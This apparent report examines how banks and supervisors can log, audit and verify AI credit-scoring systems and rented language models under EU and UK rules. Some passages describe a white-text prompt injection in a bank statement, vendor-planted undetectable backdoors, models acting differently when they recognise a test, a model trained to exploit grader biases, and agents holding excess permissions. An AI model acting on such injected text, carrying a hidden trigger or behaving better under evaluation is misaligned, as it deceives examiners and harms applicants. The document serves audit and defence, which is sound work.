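Article 12 sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, and not for credit scoring. Logs for these biometric systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

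Suppose a European bank launches a scoring system in January 2028, and in March it refuses an applicant with high debt and a short credit history. A thorough log might contain the following entries:

| Entry | Example | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and application number | 14 March 2028, 10:42, no. 58213 | Probably, since monitoring would be difficult without them |
| Model version | 4.2 | Probably, since the log must help to identify substantial modifications |
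| Cut-off | Refuse if the risk is above 18% | Unclear |
| Inputs | Debt €21,400; credit history 14 months; income missing, default value used | Unclear, since daily averages might be enough for monitoring |
| Output | Default risk 45% | Probably |
| Reasons, with the reference group and settings | High debt, then short history, compared with 100 approved applicants | The text doesn't mention reasons |
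| Human action | Officer 17 confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds | Unclear, since only the biometric list mentions people |
| Errors | Credit bureau replied at the second attempt | Probably |

A vendor that wanted to log as little as possible could argue that all three tasks concern the system rather than individual applicants. It might store only the version, the score and daily averages of the inputs. This could be enough to notice that the model had started refusing too many people, but an examiner could not reproduce any individual refusal without that applicant's inputs.

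The argument for storing the inputs is probably stronger. Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a credit score's purpose is to judge one person at a time. Engineers seem to read it similarly. *Record keeping*, a technical guide from aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, but it links the Act's first logging task to finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and the second to detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's performance. It also recommends giving each training dataset a unique identifier so that developers can trace a model back to its data.

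The case for storing reasons is weaker. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists this right alongside the right to complain to a supervisor. But the bank has to explain only if the applicant asks, and the Act does not require it to prepare an explanation when it refuses credit. If the applicant asks a year later, the bank might use a new model or a new reference group and arrive at a different main reason. The American adverse action notice is more useful to an examiner here, because the lender has to commit to its reasons soon after the decision.

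Article 12 also does not require the log to be protected from changes by the bank itself. It is much less specific than the Earnest settlement in Massachusetts, which lists the items the lender must keep for every application.

Some researchers think even the thorough log in the table would be inadequate. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody really exercises. The entry for Officer 17, for example, shows that someone clicked a button after 40 seconds, but not whether the officer read the file or had the authority to approve the loan. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* likewise argues that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight,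 and that a firm needs a named reviewer, defined powers to decide, triggers for intervention and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

### The unfinished logging standard

A technical standard could settle most of these questions. Under the Act, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. If such a standard required logs to include the inputs, most vendors would probably include them, since they would otherwise have to prove compliance some other way.

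In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, including one on logging. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared that month, while the others were still in development.

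The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, and these could list what a credit log should contain. Until one of the two documents does so, each vendor has to decide for itself. This is inconvenient for examiners and also for banks, which must choose a log format well before December 2027 if they want a compliant system by then.

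### What a supervisor may demand

The Act treats AI systems partly as products, so it assigns enforcement to "market surveillance authorities", the type of body that checks toy safety. For AI that banks use in direct connection with their financial services, this is the national authority that already supervises the banks, under the European Commission's *Article 74*. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Where the European Central Bank oversees banks, the authority should also send it any information relevant to that oversight.

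The EU's AI Office has sole authority over some AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This authority doesn't extend to systems that financial institutions provide and their own supervisors oversee. If a language model company sold banks a complete credit scoring system, the AI Office would probably supervise the company while the financial supervisor oversaw the banks.

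Providers must give the authority full access, which can be remote, to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test the system, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. The authority may also demand the source code through a reasoned request, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

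The right to training data is an advance for examiners. For the refused applicant, an examiner could check how many people with short credit histories the training data contained and how they had repaid. But the article doesn't mention the trained model, and it is debatable whether a neural network's parameters count as source code. An examiner could use the code and data to train a new copy, but it might not behave in exactly the same way. The omission is odd because elsewhere the Act expressly gives outside assessors access to trained models and their parameters where necessary. The provider's duty to keep documents for ten years doesn't mention the model either. A bank could retrain its system and delete the old version, making replay impossible, and still have every document on the list.

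The rules on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, create another gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers and deployers process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic data, would not suffice. Using sensitive data could be much more accurate than inferring ethnicity from names and addresses, as American investigators do. But the firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also keep a record of why it needed the data. An examiner who arrives later can read the test results but may be unable to repeat the test.

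For most of these duties, a firm that fails to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

### The dates that now apply

The European Parliament approved the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and conceded that the burden on firms had been "heavier than expected". The new deadline for credit assessment, among other uses, is 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review confirms. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after launch, including a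 template, which could leave providers three months to use it.

Supervisors' powers are in a different chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. In practice, the powers over high-risk systems will have little effect on credit scoring until the duties apply.

Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the Act covers a high-risk system launched before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it without an Article 12 log, while a competitor that launches one in January 2028 would need the log. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining a model on newer loans, with the same inputs and structure, is a significant change in design. If it isn't, some banks could avoid the logging duty for years and would have a reason to delay improvements that might bring their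 models under the Act.

### The ACPR's audit plans and the complaint about duplication

The ACPR expects to become the authority for high-risk AI in French finance. Beau says an internal task force is preparing a method for auditing these systems. The method should cover a system's governance, performance, robustness and cyber security. Bank examiners have long assessed most of these for older models, but Beau considers two subjects new.

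The first is explainability. Beau argues that different people need different explanations. Staff who use a system every day need to understand it well enough to avoid blind trust and automatic mistrust. The people who monitor it, and above all the auditors who review it, need more technical detail to judge whether it works reliably and follows the rules. Customers need an explanation of the decision made about them.

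The second is fairness. A model can still do harm after a protected characteristic is removed from its inputs, and lenders and insurers legitimately sort customers by risk. Beau acknowledges that this makes bias technically hard to assess and does not propose a threshold like the 0.90 ratio that Relman Colfax used for Upstart.

The ACPR has some experience of testing models directly. During on-site inspections, its staff use a tool called LUCIA to analyse large volumes of a bank's transactions and assess how well the bank's anti-money-laundering models perform. Beau doesn't announce a similar tool for credit scoring, which would be a big step beyond reading validation reports. The authority expects to need outside help, including from research institutes, specialist companies and a shared pool of experts that the French state would set up. It also plans to develop practical methods with the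 firms it supervises, and Beau warns those firms that they can't comply by ticking boxes.

Industry and academic critics object that the Act asks too much. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus's changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. This description of the Omnibus is largely fair for credit scoring, since the Omnibus left Article 12 and the bank's duties under Article 26 unchanged.

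Logging itself probably costs little. Ten kilobytes is enough to store several hundred inputs, and a bank that kept that much for each of a million applications a year would need only 10 gigabytes. Documentation, testing and legal advice are likely to cost far more. Uncertainty also raises costs, because a bank that can't tell what the law requires may have to rebuild its log.

Banks can also object that they are already subject to rules on governance, risk management and record-keeping. Beau agrees that the two sets of rules overlap but sees this as an advantage. Early comparisons by the European banking and insurance authorities suggest that financial rules already contain principles very similar to the Act's. The ACPR therefore intends to check compliance with both together, using its normal inspections as far as possible and concentrating on the riskiest systems.

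This is a good answer to the worry about paying for two inspections, but a less convincing defence of the Act. If the two sets of rules require nearly the same things, a bank can reasonably ask why the second is needed. It is needed partly because the two have different aims. Banking rules mainly protect the bank and the financial system, and a model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers does little damage to either. The AI Act also binds vendors that no bank supervisor oversees, and gives supervisors access to their training data. But the Act adds less than it could have on logging, since it refers banks back to financial rules for storing logs and leaves the contents to a standard that doesn't exist yet.

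## Language models run by outside suppliers: testing, access and proof

The AI Act lets a supervisor ask the builder of a credit system for the system's training data. If a bank builds such a system around a language model rented over the internet, the bank counts as the builder, but it has never seen the data used to train the model, which is the system's most important component. The Act requires the bank and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs, but a supplier with millions of other customers may not offer much.

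Suppose the bank uses the model to read applicants' payslips and bank statements and to write a memo recommending approval or refusal. The bank's software sends the documents and a set of instructions to the supplier's servers, which return the memo. In March, the memo recommends refusing an applicant, and a loan officer agrees. The supplier retires that version of the model in September, and an examiner opens the file the following year.

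### What the bank and its supervisor can reach

The bank controls everything until the request leaves its own network. After that, it depends on the supplier:

| Evidence about the March refusal | Bank | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The documents, instructions and memo | Yes, if it stored them | Yes, through the bank |
| The name of the model version | Yes, on the supplier's word | Yes, on the supplier's word |
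| Black-box access before September | Yes | Yes, through the bank's account |
| Black-box access after September | Only if the supplier agrees | Only if the supplier agrees |
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters) | No | Rarely |
| The training data and the supplier's own tests | Only what the supplier publishes or the contract promises | Some information, under EU rules |

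The bank shouldn't count on the supplier to keep a copy of the request. Suppliers commonly delete customers' data within weeks, often because the customers insist on it.

Suppliers give little notice, by an examiner's standards, before they retire a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice. In November 2025, it also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. A retired model may therefore still exist, but this gives the examiner no right to use it. Even with access, the examiner might not get the same memo again, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run.

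Updates are harder to notice than retirements. Suppliers often offer a dated name for one fixed version and a general name that always points to the newest. A bank that uses the general name can switch models without changing its own code. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared how well the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 told prime numbers from other numbers. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version was less likely to work through the problem in steps when asked.

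A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that ran its models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Customers got worse answers under the same model name. If a bank had recorded the model version for every application, its log would have been accurate but would not have shown the fault.

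### How well firms know the models they buy

The best evidence on how much financial firms know about their AI comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose fourth edition was published in October 2026 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the full set of questions (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

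The previous edition, from 2024, covered 118 firms, and nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The new figures are more useful because they separate bought systems from those built in-house. But firms rated their own knowledge in both surveys, and a bank has little reason to tell its regulator that it doesn't understand its own software, so actual understanding may be lower than reported.

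Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. DIGIT notes the regulators' warning that the two editions differed in respondents and scope, so the size of the increase is uncertain. According to Wraight, 54% of firms had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting them.

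Only about half of the firms that answered the full survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. This is worrying for anyone who rents a model, because a change the supplier doesn't announce may be visible only in the model's output.

### What black-box tests can show

A bank without access to a model's weights can still learn a good deal by sending the model test cases. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues used real mortgage data to give language models applications that were identical except for the applicant's race, and asked for a decision and an interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant for the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction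 to avoid bias removed most of the gap.

An examiner could run the same experiment on a bank's system and wouldn't need to estimate anyone's race from a surname, because the examiner writes the applications. The result would describe the model only on the day of the test, so a bank that had added the anti-bias instruction by then would pass.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system itself, works for any kind of model and lets the auditor choose the questions. But the supplier of a rented model could send an examiner's requests to a different version from the one that serves the bank, so the paper's claim that the answers are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong for such models.

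Black-box tests can sometimes detect such a substitution. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared samples of text from 31 commercial services with text from the original models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers. A bank could save a large set of answers when it first approves a model and compare new answers with them every week. This could show the bank that something had changed, but it would not identify the change.

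### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bank wants evidence that the model rarely misreads an applicant's income. It tests n cases and finds no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate is p, each case has a probability of 1 − p of passing. If the cases are independent, the probability that all of them pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The bank needs enough cases to make a clean result unlikely from a model that fails at rate p. The usual choice is a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives:

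n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or about 3,000 cases. Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. The table also gives the number of cases needed if the test turns up one failure, and the time a person would need to check the clean test at five minutes per memo:

| Failure rate the bank wants to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Hours of checking, no failures |
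|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 2,500 |

The 95% confidence means that if the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5% of such tests would find no errors. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even at a rate just below that, a bank with a million applications a year would still misread almost 1,000 incomes.

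The formula also requires independent cases. A bank might take 30 real applications and have software reword each of them 100 times. If the 100 versions of an application tend to pass or fail together, the bank effectively has little more than 30 independent cases, and 30 cases without a failure can only rule out a failure rate above about 9.5%.

The result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose self-employed people with foreign income make up 2% of applicants. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of them, so a test with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5% in that group. The bank can fix this by testing many more applications from the group, but only if it has thought to check that group.

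Random sampling also gives no protection against someone who chooses an input to cause a failure. An applicant could hide white text on the white background of a bank statement, telling the model to recommend approval, and no honest application in the test set would contain such an instruction. A dishonest supplier would be a worse problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, uses the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company could add a hidden way for certain customers to get approved. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no feasible amount of black-box testing would find even one input on which the tampered model behaved differently from an untampered one.

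Language models can also tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the result will be too optimistic. Real past applications, with their scanning errors and missing pages, should therefore make better tests than neat invented ones.

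The result applies only to the model the bank tested. After an update, the bank has no clean cases for the new version, and the 3,000 earlier cases are evidence only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. If the supplier updates four times a year, the bank needs 12,000 cases and 1,000 hours of checking a year to keep the same assurance. Software could check simple facts such as income much faster, but judging whether a recommendation was reasonable would be harder to automate.

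### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of access that go further. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

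White-box access makes the search for failures far more efficient. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a wrong answer and apply them, rather than sampling 30,000 applications in the hope of finding one the model gets wrong. The auditor can also retrain a copy slightly to see whether this easily brings out unwanted behaviour.

An examiner may also need information about how the supplier developed the model. For example, if the training data included the public test that the bank relied on, the model's score on that test would mean little. Testing the model may not be enough to show whether the training data included it.

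Casper and colleagues accept that suppliers have good reasons to guard their models' weights, since anyone who copied them would have the product. They suggest that a supplier could keep the weights on its own machines and let auditors run approved programs there remotely, or could invite auditors to a secure site. Either would suit a supervisor, which already handles confidential information, but few supervisors employ people who could use such access.

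In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders used in its training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then asked four teams, which didn't know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed. Four teams are a small sample, and because the fourth had neither the weights nor the training data, the comparison can't show how much each helped. But the result suggests that a bank limited to sending prompts could miss a serious flaw.

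Suppliers cannot read their own models the way a credit analyst reads a scorecard. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools in its live service, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A supervisor with full access to the weights today would therefore get better tests and some useful clues, but no dependable account of why the model recommended a refusal.

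A bank can get white-box access now by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. It can then keep the exact version for as long as it likes and let an examiner study it. However, the bank has to pay for extra hardware and staff, and the model is often less capable. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data private.

### Audit rights on paper

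EU law gives banks and their supervisors strong rights to inspect suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage their technology. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the bank's contract to give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier must cooperate with inspections. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance.

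These rights may not extend to the model itself, for two reasons. First, the bank decides which functions are critical or important, and it might not classify drafting loan memos as one of them. Second, DORA is about keeping services secure and running, so a supplier could let auditors inspect its data centre, backups and staff passwords but argue that the model's weights are irrelevant to that purpose.

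Most banks will probably review a certificate instead of sending a team to inspect the supplier. The EU's detailed rules let a bank use certificates from outside assessors or share an audit with other customers, but the bank must not rely only on certificates over time. This limit is sensible, given how many firms in the British survey relied on vendors' assurances. Under American guidance, banks also remain responsible for the models they buy.

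DORA also lets the three EU financial authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they found candidates in the registers where firms list their technology contracts, and named 19 companies on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as made up of cloud companies, data centres, network operators and sellers of specialist financial software. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

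Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable for including them.

For each designated company, a lead overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. If the company refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million in total. The recommendations aren't binding, though national supervisors can make banks suspend the service as a last resort. *Risk managers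 question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports uncertainty about how much control European regulators would have over American parent companies.

The UK has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates "critical third parties" and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together. So far it has designated nine companies:

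| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| 17 November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports the second group of designations. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. With less than a month left, the Treasury has designated the big cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and EU regulators signed an agreement in January to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers.

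The cloud designations could matter for AI, because many banks use language models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But British oversight covers only the services whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the FCA's *Critical third parties* describes the purpose of that oversight as resilience. Regulators may ask what would happen to British banks if a supplier's servers went down for two days, but the regime leaves each bank to deal with a model that stays online and misreads payslips.

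### The EU's model documentation form

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among its signatories. Its transparency chapter contains a form for documenting models.

The form covers the model's name, release date, architecture, size and intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. Each entry indicates who may see it. Businesses that build on the model, such as the bank, get some entries, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request more. The developer must update the form and keep old versions for ten years after releasing the model. An examiner who arrives 18 months after a refusal should therefore still be able to find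 the form for the right version, even if the supplier has retired the model.

The examiner would find a general description, much like the design papers for a traditional credit model. A national authority can request information only if it needs that information for its own work, such as checking a high-risk system built on the model. On the form, the developer describes how it looked for bias in the training data, but the answer could be a paragraph about methods rather than results for loan applicants.

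Under the form's "model authenticity" entry, the developer should give any available evidence of the model's identity. The suggested evidence is a secure hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) for a model that customers download, and the web address of the service for a model they use over the internet. A web address is much weaker evidence, because the supplier can put a different model behind it at any time.

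### Fingerprints and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 produces a number written as 64 characters, whether the file holds a one-page memo or a trillion weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same number.

If a supplier published the hash of each model version, it would commit itself to a particular set of weights for that version. The bank couldn't check the hash itself, because it never receives the file. But if the supplier later produced the retired model for an examiner, the examiner could compute its hash and know within minutes whether it was the same file. Publishing hashes would cost suppliers almost nothing, and they could start now. However, a matching hash wouldn't prove that the supplier had used that file to answer the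 bank's request in March.

Hardware attestation can provide better evidence of that. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's H100 chips for AI, can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The process works roughly like this:

1. The supplier publishes the hashes of the weights and of the software that runs them.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes the hash of the software it loads, and that software checks the weights.
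3. The bank sends a random number, and the hardware returns a report containing this number and the hashes, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The bank checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. The protected software signs each answer together with the bank's request.

The random number stops the supplier from reusing an old report. The signature in the last step is the most useful part for an examiner, because the bank can file it with the memo as a receipt. If someone at the bank later changed the applicant's income or the model's recommendation, the signature would no longer match. None of the ordinary bank records in the earlier cases had this protection. However, an examiner can't tell from a receipt whether the bank has deleted a whole file, unless someone else holds a list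 of the receipts.

Attestation adds little processing time. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that the GPU's protected mode slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, and that the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

The weakness of attestation is that everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines and showed that an attacker could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the cloud company or the supplier, whose honesty the bank is trying to check. Attestation is probably good enough for an ordinary commercial supplier with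 a reputation to lose, but it would be less convincing in a case of suspected fraud.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the information behind it. Here, the supplier would prove to the bank that it knows a set of weights with the published fingerprint, and that running the model with those weights on a particular input gives a particular output.

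To make the proof, the supplier turns the model's entire calculation into a very large system of equations in whole numbers. It commits to all the intermediate values, much as it did to the weights, so that it can't change them afterwards. The verifier's software then checks the equations at randomly chosen points. A false calculation would break the equations almost everywhere, so the chance of it passing is negligible. Multiplication and addition are fairly easy to handle this way, but other operations, such as the exponentials that determine how much each word influences the others, need precomputed tables and add a lot of computation.

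The price is very high compared with attestation. These are published results from 2024 and 2025:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | About 0.1 billion | About an hour |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 0.1 billion | Under 25 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3 | 8 billion | About 150 seconds for each token, on one processor core |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes, on one graphics processor |

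A token is a word or part of a word. At 150 seconds per token, proving a 500-token memo would take almost 21 hours, although more processor cores would shorten this. The zkLLM figure covers one pass of the model over a text of about 2,000 tokens. The proofs are small and quick to check. A zkLLM proof takes up less than 200 kilobytes, and the bank can verify it in a few seconds.

The models in the table are tiny by current standards. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours on zkLLM's hardware. This estimate is crude because many large models use only part of their weights for each token, and the methods are improving quickly. The proving time for GPT-2 fell from an hour to 25 seconds in about a year, though on different equipment. The whole-number arithmetic also differs slightly from the arithmetic that suppliers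 normally use, so a supplier would have to run the provable version of the model in its live service or accept that some proofs won't match the service's output.

Examiners don't need a proof for every loan memo, which would be impractical at 19 hours each. If the supplier has committed to its weights and signed its answers, it can produce a proof months later, when an examiner asks about a particular refusal. A day of computing is practical for one disputed loan. The supplier would have to keep the weights, and the bank would have to keep the exact request.

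A bank could also demand proofs for a random sample of answers, chosen after the supplier has sent them. Suppose the supplier secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests. The chance that 100 random checks would all miss this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation is the same as for the failure-free tests, but sampling works better here because a supplier has to cheat often to save money.

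Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof is evidence that a model is accurate, fair or secure. A model could pass both checks while misreading every foreign payslip or requiring an extra 120 points of credit score from Black applicants. It could also pass with a secret backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights that the supplier has fingerprinted. In the Anthropic incident of 2025, attestation could have certified that the faulty software was running exactly as loaded.

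The proof can connect the refusal to earlier tests. If the bank ran 3,000 clean cases in January and can prove that the same model with the same settings answered in March, the January result still applies to applicants like those it tested. But if the refused applicant was self-employed with income from abroad, and the January sample contained only 60 such people, the examiner has rather limited evidence about how the model treats her, even with proof that the model is the same.

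## Recording and replaying the decisions of AI agents

A bank that asks a language model for one memo has one request and one reply to keep. An AI agent, a system that uses a language model and tools to complete a task in several steps, produces much more to record. Suppose the bank replaces its memo-writing model with an agent that looks up the applicant's documents and the lending policy, calls the bank's credit model for a score, drafts a decision and passes it to a loan officer. The agent chooses some of these steps itself, so an examiner who opens a file 18 months later can't assume that it took the same steps for every applicant.

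### What to record at each step

To reconstruct a refusal, the examiner needs roughly the following:

| Step | What the bank should record | What the examiner can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the case | Case number, instructions, model version, settings, available tools and permissions | Which system handled the case, and what it had the power to do |
| It gathers documents | Each search, and the exact text it returned, in order | What the agent had in front of it |
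| It calls the credit model | Inputs sent, model version, score returned, errors and repeat attempts | Whether the score belongs to this applicant |
| It drafts a decision | The full prompt (everything sent to the language model), the raw reply, and the decision the bank's software extracted from it | Whether "refuse" came from the model or from a default in the software |
| A loan officer reviews it | The draft as the officer saw it, documents opened, edits, time taken, final decision | Whether the officer changed or checked anything |

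The documents the agent read are the easiest part of the record to lose. If the log contains only a link to the lending policy, an examiner who follows it will find the current policy, which may differ from the one the agent used. The bank has to keep either the text the agent received or its version number together with every old version of the policy.

A bank can also record why its software picked each document. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested a search system that ties each piece of evidence to a company, a filing and a page. On 145 questions about company filings, every item the system selected had a complete link to its source, and none concerned the wrong company. With two keyword-based methods, 17% and 20% of the selected items concerned the wrong company. But traceable evidence did not ensure correct answers, since all the search methods led to correct answers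 on only 10% to 12% of the questions.

### What one lender's agents failed to record

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give the most detailed account of these records in practice. They deployed agents to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The old process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

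None of the agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) produced by itself an adequate evidence record for a decision. The tools logged their calls without the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refusal had no reliable way to find the searches and policy checks behind it. US regulators had the same problem with share orders in 2010, when the records of brokers and exchanges had no number in common.

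The remedy was also similar. Every tool call must now carry the case number, which auditors can use to find the whole chain. The team had to change, retest and revalidate every existing tool to add it. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers must design tools for audit before building them. Their experience supports a slightly weaker claim, since they managed to add the numbers later. But the change presumably did not help with cases the lender had already decided.

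Auditors also found that the agents ran under accounts with far more permissions than their tasks required. Nobody had found any misuse, but the lender couldn't justify the access or show that the agents had been unable to go beyond their tasks.

The worst failure involved an out-of-date policy. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with good credit scores, but the agents kept applying it to them while the new document awaited human approval. Internal audit discovered this, not the system's own monitoring. The lender now records the identifier, version and retrieval time of each policy document. An examiner would still have to compare that version with the compliance team's list of policies in force, because an accurate log can record the use of the wrong policy.

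Guda and colleagues also designed an automatic check that runs before a decision becomes final. It looks for gaps in the sequence of events, unauthorised tools, outdated policies and personal data that has not been removed, and it sends any incomplete case to a human. They proved that a case passes only if it meets all their conditions, assuming that every tool call goes through the logging layer and that nobody can secretly rewrite the log. They accept that a complete record may still describe a wrong decision. Their evidence comes from one deployment, which they built themselves and whose records are confidential, so other lenders' experience may differ.

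### Why a replay can give a different answer

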